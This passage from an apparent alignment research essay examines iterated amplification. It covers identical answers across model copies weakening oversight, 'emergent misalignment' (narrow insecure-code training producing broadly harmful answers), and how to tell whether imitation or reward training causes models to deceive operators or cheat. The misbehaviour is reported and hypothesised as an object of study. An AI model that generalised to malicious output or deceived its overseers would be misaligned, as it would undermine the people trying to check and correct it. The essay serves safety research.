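Loss of variety could affect the safety of amplification as well as its fidelity. Christiano hoped that several independent checks would catch a problem that one check might miss. When Park and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 without any information about a participant, all 200 runs gave the same answer to 83% of the survey questions. An overseer who consults 200 copies of such a model will often learn no more than from consulting one, because all the copies will give the same answer even when it is wrong.

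The later training also seems to suppress some human traits by design. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess at predicting answers to questions about manipulating others or believing in conspiracies. Hu and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that safety training inhibits such views. A benign imitator of H should not manipulate people, so Christiano would presumably accept this departure from human behaviour, unless it also makes a model worse at recognising manipulation by others.

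### When narrow training has broad effects

Much smaller amounts of training can change how a model behaves in areas the training didn't cover. Betley and colleagues drew attention to this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may begin to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

This kind of training can be plain imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce the examples it sees. The effect therefore matters for distillation even if developers never train with reward. They cannot assume that training A[1] on one kind of question will leave its other behaviour unchanged.

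Imitation may explain the effect. A model trained on the work of many writers has to infer who is writing the current text. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the writer is a careful programmer rather than a malicious one, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a careful one to write each insecure program. After three such programs the two are equally likely, and after six the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the programmer is malicious. If the model then imitated this writer, its output would be malicious on other subjects too.

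In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why the damage is much worse on some questions than others. They found that the internal activity a question produced before the narrow training could help predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards. This was true of both the pretrained model and its assistant version. They also found that the training shifted the model's activity in fairly similar ways on the narrow examples and on the unrelated test questions.

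Both findings fit the idea that narrow training strengthens something the model had already learned from text, but they also fit other explanations. The researchers saw only tentative signs that a pretrained model's scores rise and fall with those of the misaligned one. They also tried different training schedules on a narrow task, hoping to find a version of the model that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. The search was limited and covered only one task, so such versions may still exist.

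In iterated amplification, the examples come from a trusted system, so a model trained on them should be unlikely to infer that a malicious writer produced them. The danger is greater if an earlier model has introduced a consistent flaw that the overseer did not notice. A[4] might then generalize from the flaw as well as repeat it.

Centaur shows that training can also have good effects beyond the training data. Training a small number of added weights on some experiments improved its predictions in others with different rules and subjects. Christiano's hope that a model will learn H's judgement along with H's answers depends on this kind of generalisation. Emergent misalignment might be what happens when a model generalises in the wrong way.

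### The missing comparison

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what a system trained to imitate people would do. The leading models of 2026 are no longer a clean test of this, because developers also train them heavily on reward, including reward for completing long tasks. If such a model deceives its operators, the cause could be the deception in human writing, the training on reward, or both. The cause of good behaviour is just as unclear, because later training may have added it.

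Separating these causes would take two copies of one pretrained model. Developers would train one only to imitate detailed records of H's work and the other to earn reward on the same tasks, then put both in unfamiliar situations where cheating or gaining access would be advantageous. They would also need to know what H does in those situations. The 13 pairs in the benchmark come closest, but the assistant versions had learned from both examples and ratings, and the task was to predict opinions rather than do work, so the benchmark cannot show whether reward increases the share of betrayal, as Byrnes expects.

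Survey answers are also a poor substitute for H's working day because matching H's answers one by one is the wrong test of a day's work. If H made 100 decisions in a day and would independently repeat each one 80% of the time, the chance of H repeating all of them would be about one in five billion. Developers would need to know whether the imitator notices its mistakes, when it asks for help, and what it does with an opportunity that H would refuse.
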